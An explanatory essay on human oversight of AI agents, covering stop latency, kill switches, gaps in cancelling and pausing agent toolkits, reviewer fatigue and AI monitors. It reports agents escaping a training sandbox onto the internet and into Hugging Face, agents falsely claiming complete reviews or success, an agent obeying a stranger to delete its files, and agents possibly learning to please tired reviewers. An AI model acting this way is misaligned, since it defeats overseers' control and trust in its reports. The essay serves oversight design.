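If the agent stops by default when nobody answers, any missed review can stall it. Between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., a two-hour interval requires reviews at midnight, 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. If the engineer answers each one with 90% probability, independently, the agent has a 73% chance of getting through the night without stalling. Hourly reviews lower that chance to 48%, because there are seven to answer. Adding a backup who also answers 90% of the time, independently of the engineer, raises it to 97% with two-hour reviews and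 93% with hourly ones. Shorter intervals therefore need more people on call, and the formula for the best interval leaves out that cost.

One absence can also halt many agents. If one engineer oversees twelve agents, a flat phone battery stops all of them. For the database this means a late start in the morning, but if an agent that resets customers' passwords stopped, people would stay locked out until someone woke up. That agent needs a narrower default, in which it keeps handling routine resets and refuses anything unusual. AWS recommends monitoring the queue of waiting approvals, which can reveal a missing reviewer before all the agents have stopped.

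Stalled work puts pressure on the people who can restart it. The NSW Ministry of Transport found that punctuality had become the dominant concern at the State Rail Authority, often at the expense of safety. The timetable allowed 19 minutes from Waterfall to Stanwell Park, a trip that took about 20.5 minutes at the legal speed. An engineer with eleven halted agents and a sales team waiting for its data has a similar reason to hurry. It helps to give reviewers an option between approval and refusal. An engineer who is too tired at 2 a.m. to judge 4,000 merges should be able to leave the agent on reduced powers until morning, and the company shouldn't count that as a missed review.

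Many overnight tasks don't need a reviewer at night. The agent can start at 10 p.m. with permission only to read and propose, and have a list of proposed merges ready by 6 a.m. The engineer checks the list at 9 a.m., and a script applies the approved merges while people are around to notice problems.

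## How an override stops a running system

An engineer who notices a problem still has to stop it. Suppose the company also runs the database agent in the afternoon, when it corrects 20 addresses a minute and emails each customer to confirm the change. Two sub-agents help it. At 2 p.m. it starts giving customers the wrong postcodes. A complete stop takes seven steps:

1. Someone notices, perhaps because a customer complains or a monitoring program raises an alert.
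2. Someone with the authority to stop the agent decides to do so.
3. The order reaches the harness, which refuses any further actions from the agent.
4. The harness and the database end the commands that are already running.
5. The server that issues credentials cancels those of the agent and its sub-agents, so anything the harness has missed loses access.
6. Engineers find and stop the remaining sub-agents, queued jobs and scheduled tasks.
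7. Engineers use the log to undo the damage.

The first six steps make up the stop latency, the time from the first harmful action until the system stops. If the engineer takes five minutes to notice and three to decide, and the order takes two minutes to take effect, the latency is ten minutes and the agent changes 200 addresses. At three minutes per address, repairing them takes ten hours.

A better stop button has a limited effect. Even if the order took effect instantly, the agent would change 160 addresses. An alert that cut the time to notice from five minutes to one would reduce the number to 120.

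An agent that works ten times faster changes 2,000 addresses in the same ten minutes. To keep the damage at 200, people would have to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent within one minute, which is unrealistic. An action cap or an automatic alarm therefore has to stop fast agents in most cases, and people use the override for the cases those miss.

### Noticing and deciding

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training environment that should have kept it offline. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through to an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The monitoring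 worked quite well, and nearly all the delay came after it went off. An agent making 20 changes a minute would make 240 in the 12 minutes before such an alert and 3,000 in the two and a half hours after it.

People can also see an alert and decide not to stop the system. On 27 June a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation, and the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face shut the attack down but couldn't tell who was behind it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found out four days later that its own agents were responsible. The June decision may have looked reasonable at the time. A written rule, such as pausing any evaluation with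 unexplained network activity until someone explains it, would have removed the need for a judgement call.

People with the authority to stop a system don't always use it. Perez, a law professor, describes a February 2026 accident at a Boston-area subway station in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may press. He died ten days later. An on-call engineer has a clearer duty to act than a passing rider, but a company should still name the person who must act and practise the decision with them.

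The opposite error is to obey anyone who gives a stop order. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger posing as its owner told it to. Stop orders should therefore go to the harness, which can verify who sent them, and a stop should never include deleting anything. A company can then let many employees pause an agent, since a mistaken pause is easy to reverse, but let only a few restart it.

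Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from the AI Incident Database and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. These incidents involved all kinds of AI, including deepfakes and biased risk scores, where somebody often could have intervened but nobody had clear authority to do so. In incidents involving agents, people mostly lacked the technical means to intervene.

### Ending work already under way

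The agent's last command may still take effect after the harness receives the order to stop. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used toolkits, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using short programs that ran without a model and recorded exactly when each action took effect. In all five Python toolkits, a tool running on a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) could complete its action after the software had reported the run as cancelled. In the sixth toolkit, written in JavaScript, this happened even with a simpler kind of tool that three of the Python toolkits cancelled cleanly.

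Usually only the one action in progress gets through. That sounds minor, but the one action may be a script that rewrites 200,000 records.

Pausing has a similar gap. In the five toolkits with approval gates, if an agent proposed two actions together and only one needed approval, the other ran while that one waited. An engineer who sees "paused" may wrongly believe that nothing is changing. Khan first tested live models on tasks written so that an action could run during a pause, and one did in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap probably matters less in everyday use than in the first test.

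Resuming a paused system can also do damage. LangGraph reruns a paused step from its beginning, so an action the agent took in that step before the pause, such as issuing a $40 refund, can happen twice.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the toolkit, like the external gate for deletions. Every action must pass through it, and it closes when someone cancels the run. It blocked every failure in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. It can't block an action that reaches the database by another route, so the company should also revoke the agent's credentials. Perez points out that cutting off the software that carries out the model's requests works whatever the model writes. This is useful if an agent might have its own reasons to keep going.

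Engineers should cancel credentials before they look for sub-agents, because otherwise the sub-agents keep working during the search. Many companies run software that automatically restarts crashed programs, and unless the engineers turn it off before they end the agent, the agent may be running again a minute later. Engineers can find the agent's sub-agents, queued jobs and scheduled tasks quickly if the harness labels each one with the number of the run that created it. Without labels, they have to guess which of the company's jobs belong to the agent.

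### What a stop can't take back

By 2:10 p.m. the agent has stopped, but 200 customers have received emails confirming the wrong postcode. If the agent had also put a faulty address form on the company's website, the form would keep saving wrong postcodes, because it runs without the model.

Some products sold as kill switches cover only part of the sequence. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike released one that cuts off an agent's access to its models. Controls over devices, cloud systems and identities were still in development, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026). CrowdStrike (2026) presents the feature as a foundation for wider containment, which seems fair, because cutting off the model alone does not stop scripts that are already running.

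Copies running elsewhere are even harder to stop. A sub-agent may use a different provider's model through a different account, in which case cutting off the first provider leaves it running. Stan notes that switching off a whole model is difficult because large models run in many data centres, built so that no single failure takes them down, and the developer may not control all of them.

Engineers can put the old form back on the website, but the company can only send a correction after a wrong email, and it can't take back a leaked customer list. The best remedy is to delay actions that nobody can undo. If the harness holds each outgoing email for 15 minutes, a stop with a latency of ten minutes catches all 200 emails before they go out. The delay has to be longer than the stop latency, which is one good reason to measure that latency.

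### Responses short of a shutdown

An engineer who can only shut everything down may wait for certainty before doing it. Milder responses are easier to use early.

| Response | When it is better than a full shutdown | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause the agent | Someone needs a few minutes to find out whether anything is wrong | Urgent work waits |
| Slow it down | The signs are weak and customers need the service | Any harm continues, only more slowly |
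| Remove one tool | The fault affects one kind of action, such as emails | The agent may do the same harm with another tool |
| Revoke its access to a system | That system is at risk, or engineers don't trust the harness | Work may stop half-finished |
| Stop the model | The model is misbehaving, but the ordinary software around it is sound | Scripts and deployed code keep running |
| Restore an earlier version | A recent change caused the fault, and the old version is known to work | Engineers may have the wrong cause |

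Slowing the agent from 20 changes a minute to two would allow at most 20 more wrong addresses during a ten-minute investigation. That's a good choice if the alarm is probably false. If the agent is emailing the customer list to a stranger, slowing it down is useless, and the engineer should revoke its access at once.

ServiceNow, which sells business software, also favours graded containment, with the response depending on an agent's risk, its permissions and the business processes that rely on it (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*). ServiceNow has a commercial interest in this view, but a password-reset agent and an agent that drafts newsletters clearly don't need the same response.

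Companies have to build the milder responses in advance. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, Perez explains, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter against the weakness the government had pointed to. Restoring access in stages is also good practice for smaller systems. The database agent could restart with 50 corrections, followed by a review, before it goes back to full speed.

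With six options, people may start with the weakest and stay there too long. A time limit on each option helps. For example, if nobody has found the cause ten minutes after a slowdown, the harness could pause the agent automatically.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American broker, lost control of the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. While handling 212 customer orders, the software made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

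Knight was supposed to install new code on eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally had a counter that stopped trading when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old code still worked. When the new orders set off the old code, it kept trading after they were complete.

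Staff could have prevented the loss. At about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems began sending employees emails that mentioned the error, 97 in all. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

When trading began, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to find the fault while the software kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too.

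The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for a person to react but not for an automatic block. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some trading by another group.

### The rules for automated trading

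The US market access rule already applied to Knight in 2012. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

European rules also require an override. Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's algorithmic trading rules that Britain kept after Brexit, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), has explained that firms don't have to connect all their systems to a single button.

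*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority publishes, requires exchanges to have their own kill function. An exchange must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member is technically unable to do so, when the exchange finds erroneous duplicate orders, or when a regulator suspends trading.

Much of this applies to agents. A cap should block actions that exceed it, because a number on a screen only helps if somebody reads it. The company should write down when to disconnect an agent, and engineers should disconnect it before looking for the cause. They should restore an earlier version only if they know which version is at fault, because a hurried guess made Knight's problem worse. The log should link every action to the agent that took it. Somebody outside the team that runs the agent, such as the database administrator, should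 also be able to cut it off, as an exchange can cut off a broker.

Trading is easier to stop in one respect, because orders have a standard form and a firm can cancel the unexecuted ones with a standard command. An agent's emails, payments and code changes each need a different procedure. Even in trading, the kill function doesn't undo completed trades, which caused Knight's losses that morning.

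### Why an override needs tests

Knight's counter was broken for seven years, and nobody noticed because nobody needed it. Overrides are prone to this kind of hidden fault because an expired password or a renamed server can disable a stop button without affecting the agent's normal work.

Suppose hidden faults arise at random at a rate of λ a month, and a test every T months finds and repairs them. At a time t after a test, the chance that the override is broken is about λt. It rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average chance that the override fails when someone needs it is about

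λT/2.

With 0.02 faults a month, the average chance that a fault is present is 12% with yearly tests and 1% with monthly tests. The approximation works only while λT, the fault rate multiplied by the time between tests, is small. Without any tests, the chance of a fault after five years would be about 70%.

A second, independent override greatly lowers the chance that the company can't stop the system. If the company tests both once a year on the same day, the chance that both are broken averages about 2%. Testing them six months apart lowers that to 1.2%, because they are then never both a year past their last test. The calculation assumes that one fault can't disable both, so it doesn't apply to two buttons that use the same server.

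The formula also assumes that a test finds every fault. A test that only checks whether the button turns red would have missed all the failures that Khan found. In a better test, the agent runs on a copy of the database with a long script in progress, two sub-agents at work and a job scheduled for five minutes later. An engineer gives the stop order, waits ten minutes, and looks for any change timestamped after the order. This test also gives the company a measured value for the two-minute figure in the latency calculation. To measure the five-minute and three-minute figures, the company has to test people as well, by planting a harmless fault without warning the engineer on call.

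Some faults come from changes to a system, as at Knight, so testing the override on a fixed schedule isn't enough. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have methods for testing their algorithms before they deploy or substantially update them. Companies should also test the override after every significant change to the agent, the harness or the database. In September 2026, California's governor ordered officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works, Stan reports.

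### When others depend on the agent

A tested override can still go unused if stopping the agent is too expensive. Suppose a stop costs C dollars in lost work and a real fault, left alone, would cost H dollars. If p is the chance that the fault is real, stopping is worthwhile when p is greater than C/H.

In the agent's first month, staff can still do its work by hand, so stopping it costs $500. If a real fault would cost $10,000, the engineer should stop the agent once the chance of a fault reaches 5%. A year later, the warehouse prints its shipping labels directly from the agent's address corrections, and a stop costs $5,000. The engineer should then wait until the chance of a fault reaches 50%. If it takes ten more minutes to become that sure, the agent changes another 200 addresses in the meantime.

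The engineer's hesitation is reasonable in this example. The company made its mistake earlier, when it let the cost of a stop grow tenfold. If a stop costs more than the fault would, the override is useless in practice, however well it works in tests. Knight's router handled about 1% of US stock trading, so disconnecting it on a suspicion would have been expensive. That would still have cost far less than the $10 million a minute Knight was losing, but staff with a slow and incomplete screen had no good way of knowing that.

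People may hesitate longer than the formula recommends, because everyone sees the cost of a false alarm and knows who caused it. Managers can correct for this by expecting some false alarms. If each stop costs $500 and only one in five turns out to be necessary, the company pays $2,500 for each $10,000 loss it avoids.

The other remedy is to limit how much a stop disrupts the work. Staff soon can't do all of the agent's work by hand. At three minutes an address, it would take 60 people to replace an agent that corrects 20 a minute. But a few people could correct the addresses on parcels that have to leave that day, provided they still know how. The company could turn the agent off for one afternoon a month and have them do this, which would also serve as the monthly test of the override. If the warehouse can't get through that afternoon, the company depends too much on the agent and should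 fix that before giving it more work.

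## What the human reviewer catches

An agent can take 600 actions in half an hour. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each needs 100 minutes to read them, so keeping up with a single agent would take more than three people doing nothing else. Ten seconds is optimistic. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed people an agent's request with the full history of the run in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, and the median decision took 38.6 seconds. At that speed, reviewing the 600 actions would take almost six and a half hours.

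A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each action can read 60 in a ten-minute review, so if the agent has taken 2,400 actions since the last check, the reviewer has to sample. A random sample of 60 has a 2.5% chance of including any particular action. But if the agent repeats a mistake in 5% of its actions, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one example. A short review can therefore catch a bad rule for matching duplicates, but it will probably miss a single email containing the customer list unless the reviewer searches the log for emails. The chance of catching either mistake is lower than these figures, because in experiments people often fail to recognise mistakes they see.

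### How people supervise agents now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the median turn, meaning the stretch from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. (In Anthropic's toolkit, "turn" instead means a single call to the model.) The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, then fell somewhat.

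People also changed how they supervised as they gained experience. Newer users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, though involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Of the actions sampled, 0.8% appeared irreversible, or about five in every 600.

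These figures are rough. Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, and it judged each call separately, so it could miss harm that arises only from a combination of calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where results are unusually easy for people to check.

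By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently push back on some things, though a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a single command.

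In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A company that sees a user approve 500 requests in a row therefore shouldn't conclude that the user trusts the agent and no longer needs to see the requests.

Many people have stopped reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the incidents. In 31 reports, some among those 80, a person had seen a prompt that didn't show what the command would do to the files.

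### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Under EU law, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to guard against it, but this is difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

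Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would reveal little. The experiment had no group reviewing human-written code, so some of the misses may come from the ordinary difficulty of debugging rather than from special trust in machines.

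Attention also declines over a long session. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be due to differences between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

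The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer protecting a real customer database may catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing human approval with an automated check. Even so, a reviewer would have to do several times better than the testers before anyone could rely on approvals alone.

Seeing an agent fail restores a reviewer's attention only briefly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a hidden defect 12 times out of 24 when the agent's code had visibly failed in the previous task, but only once in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer who has caught one error should look hardest at the work that immediately follows.

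**Loss of skill.** People need to understand the work to find faults in it. In the same experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who stop doing a task because an agent does it may lose the ability to review it, and newcomers may never acquire that ability.

The evidence on learning is stronger than the evidence on forgetting. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show how much an experienced engineer forgets after a year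 of supervising agents.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make all of this worse. Users have to pursue their own goal while also judging plans, tool calls and results that arrive faster than they can read them, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. As they do less of the work, they also lose the skills and situational awareness they would need to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system can do alone, the less prepared its operators are for the rare case when it fails.

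The most worrying risk they raise is a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is easier to measure than correct work.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, sometimes many steps into a plan. The distinction is fair, but much of their evidence comes from self-reports, essay writing and older kinds of automation. This evidence makes the problem plausible but doesn't show how large it is among people who supervise agents, and the training loop is still a hypothesis.

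In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that having a human involved makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor avoid blame. Green proposed that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Before letting an agent run overnight, a company could apply the same test to a two-hour check by measuring what its reviewers catch.

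Anthropic interprets its own data more hopefully, arguing that experienced users still oversee the agent but now do so by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action, which would explain why they interrupt more. It therefore opposes rules that require a human to approve every action. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) supports part of this view. Developers in that study also set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results, so counting approvals misses much of their oversight.

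But interruptions are weak evidence of good monitoring. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In both cases they were steering the work. An interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment, but the figures don't measure how many harmful actions went unnoticed. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

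Watching an agent work can help when people do it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs when they supervised an agent. They often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. However, several people missed actions because the screen changed too quickly while they were reading the agent's plan. Nobody is watching the database agent at 2 a.m., so its check has to work for a reviewer who arrives later.

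### Fewer and better-placed gates

If people stop reading after dozens of prompts, an obvious remedy is to send fewer. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task.

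| Who decided | Requests per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model let some actions through and asked the user about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own standing rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model asked about all seven actions that went beyond the task, so users with ten prompts had the same chances to refuse as users with 18, but they didn't use those chances any better. The session took only about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for fatigue to matter, so having fewer prompts should help more on a long shift.

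Standing rules did worst because people mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the resulting requests that went beyond the task. Yan assigned only some participants at random, so the comparison is imperfect. Some approvals also may not have been mistakes. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they might well have wanted.

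The "never" rules blocked every action they covered without taking any of a reviewer's time. A company should therefore use bans where it can and save its gates for actions that are sometimes right. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, gates on those alone would produce about five requests in half an hour instead of 600. At 38.6 seconds each, they would take the reviewer about three minutes.

### Evidence instead of the agent's report

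A reviewer with ten minutes to check 2,400 actions will be tempted to read the agent's own summary instead. That summary is weak evidence, because the model that wrote it is the same one that made any mistakes.

Agents also report work they haven't done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it, so the true gaps were larger. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every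 file.

The problem also appears in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of claims that users had challenged, the most common fault was overstated success, such as saying that a fix worked when nothing in the record showed it.

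An agent's reports on its own work are least useful when something has gone wrong. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success at the end of 64 of those failures. The researchers found no sign of strategic deception, so a reviewer can't avoid the problem by trusting only agents that seem honest. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) sensibly argues that an agent's progress reports can help people diagnose a problem, but that people shouldn't rely on them alone to establish what happened when software can record it directly.

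Better evidence improves reviewers' decisions. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name look fine, so only someone who knows where the file's contents came from would refuse. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and showed each person one of four displays.

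| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement linking the action to earlier steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

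Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The last improvement, from the log to the linked statement, may be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, but they approved more than half with a bare prompt, which many products still use. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line.

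A clearer display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed (77% compared with 73%). When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the ordinary display.

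The interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent classed as met, even if the agent was wrong, so part of the display was just the agent's own report. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a separate recorder and left the judgment to the reviewer, which is safer. For the database, the harness could show ten merges beside the matching invoices, without a tick.

### Minimum review times

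The evidence for a minimum review time is indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This is a correlation, and fixing a defect itself takes time, so the difference doesn't show that requiring five more minutes of review would have helped participants catch the defects they missed.

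People can also wait out a timer while reading something else, and software can't easily detect this because careful reviewers may look idle too. Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. A company that rewarded clicks and keystrokes would therefore favour reviewers who are more likely to miss defects.

A longer minimum review time also reduces the number of agents that one person can check. Raising the minimum from ten minutes to 20 would cut that number from twelve to six every two hours. Review times are probably more useful as a warning that reviewers aren't reading what they approve. If someone approves 50 deletions in a minute, they haven't read them, and the harness can hold the batch for another person to review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate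 stays the same, or that don't get longer as the work becomes more complex.

### Planted errors

A company can find out what its reviewers catch by planting known errors. Anthropic's experiment shows how to do this safely by changing only the text on the screen, so that approving the dangerous command never ran it. The harness could likewise show a false request to delete an active customer and discard it whatever the reviewer answers.

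The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can also be used to estimate how many real errors they missed. If they catch 70% of the planted errors and find 35 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which they missed about 15. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, the estimate of missed errors will be too low.

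Estimating one reviewer's detection rate accurately takes many tests. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Comparing whole teams or different displays makes more sense. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 seminar, and include detecting wrong outputs among their measures of effective oversight.

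Feedback may also improve reviewers' performance. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants had also gained practice by then, so feedback explains only part of the improvement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that testing reviewers with planted errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to look for those errors instead of real ones. Managers who use the scores to punish reviewers will make both problems worse.

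### A second reviewer

A second reviewer will add less than if the two caught errors independently, because some errors are hard for everyone and the second reviewer mostly finds the easy ones again. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of people who fixed the hidden defect ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Suppose half of all errors are as hard as the first and half as easy as the second. One reviewer then catches 42% on average and two catch 55%, whereas two independent reviewers who each catch 42% would together catch 66%.

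It helps to give the two reviewers different evidence. One could read the harness's log while the other compares merged customers with old invoices. The second should also decide before seeing the first's verdict, because people tend to agree with an answer they've already seen. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer shouldn't benefit from the work being approved. Two reviews take twice as much reviewer time, so the second is best kept for actions that would do serious harm.

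### Help from another AI

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its experiment (89%), and the rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Software can also test what a command does instead of guessing from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026) ran each command in a copy of the workspace and showed the effects to an independent automated approver. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the rate of harmful outcomes was 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. The approver blocked only 1% of the matching safe tasks.

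AI can also help reviewers decide where to look. Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that detects signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and unusual changes on the screen. It flagged 42% of failing runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised a false alarm in about 7% of successful ones. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its work. It separated faithful from unfaithful reports much better than a model simply asked to find false claims. A reviewer with ten minutes will use them far better by starting with the flagged runs and doubtful claims than by starting at the top of the log.

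The drawback is that the reviewer now depends on a second AI. People rarely check work that the AI has cleared, so the errors it misses usually go through. It can also make the same errors as the agent it checks, particularly if both use the same model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that AI judges treat an agent's confident closing message as evidence that the task is complete. A hurried human who reads only the summary makes the same mistake.

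Adding a human reviewer after an AI check may help less than people expect. Of the 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's AI check let through, the testers refused only six. Adding their review would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That makes sense if they review a few such changes carefully, with good evidence, but not if the changes arrive among hundreds of routine prompts.

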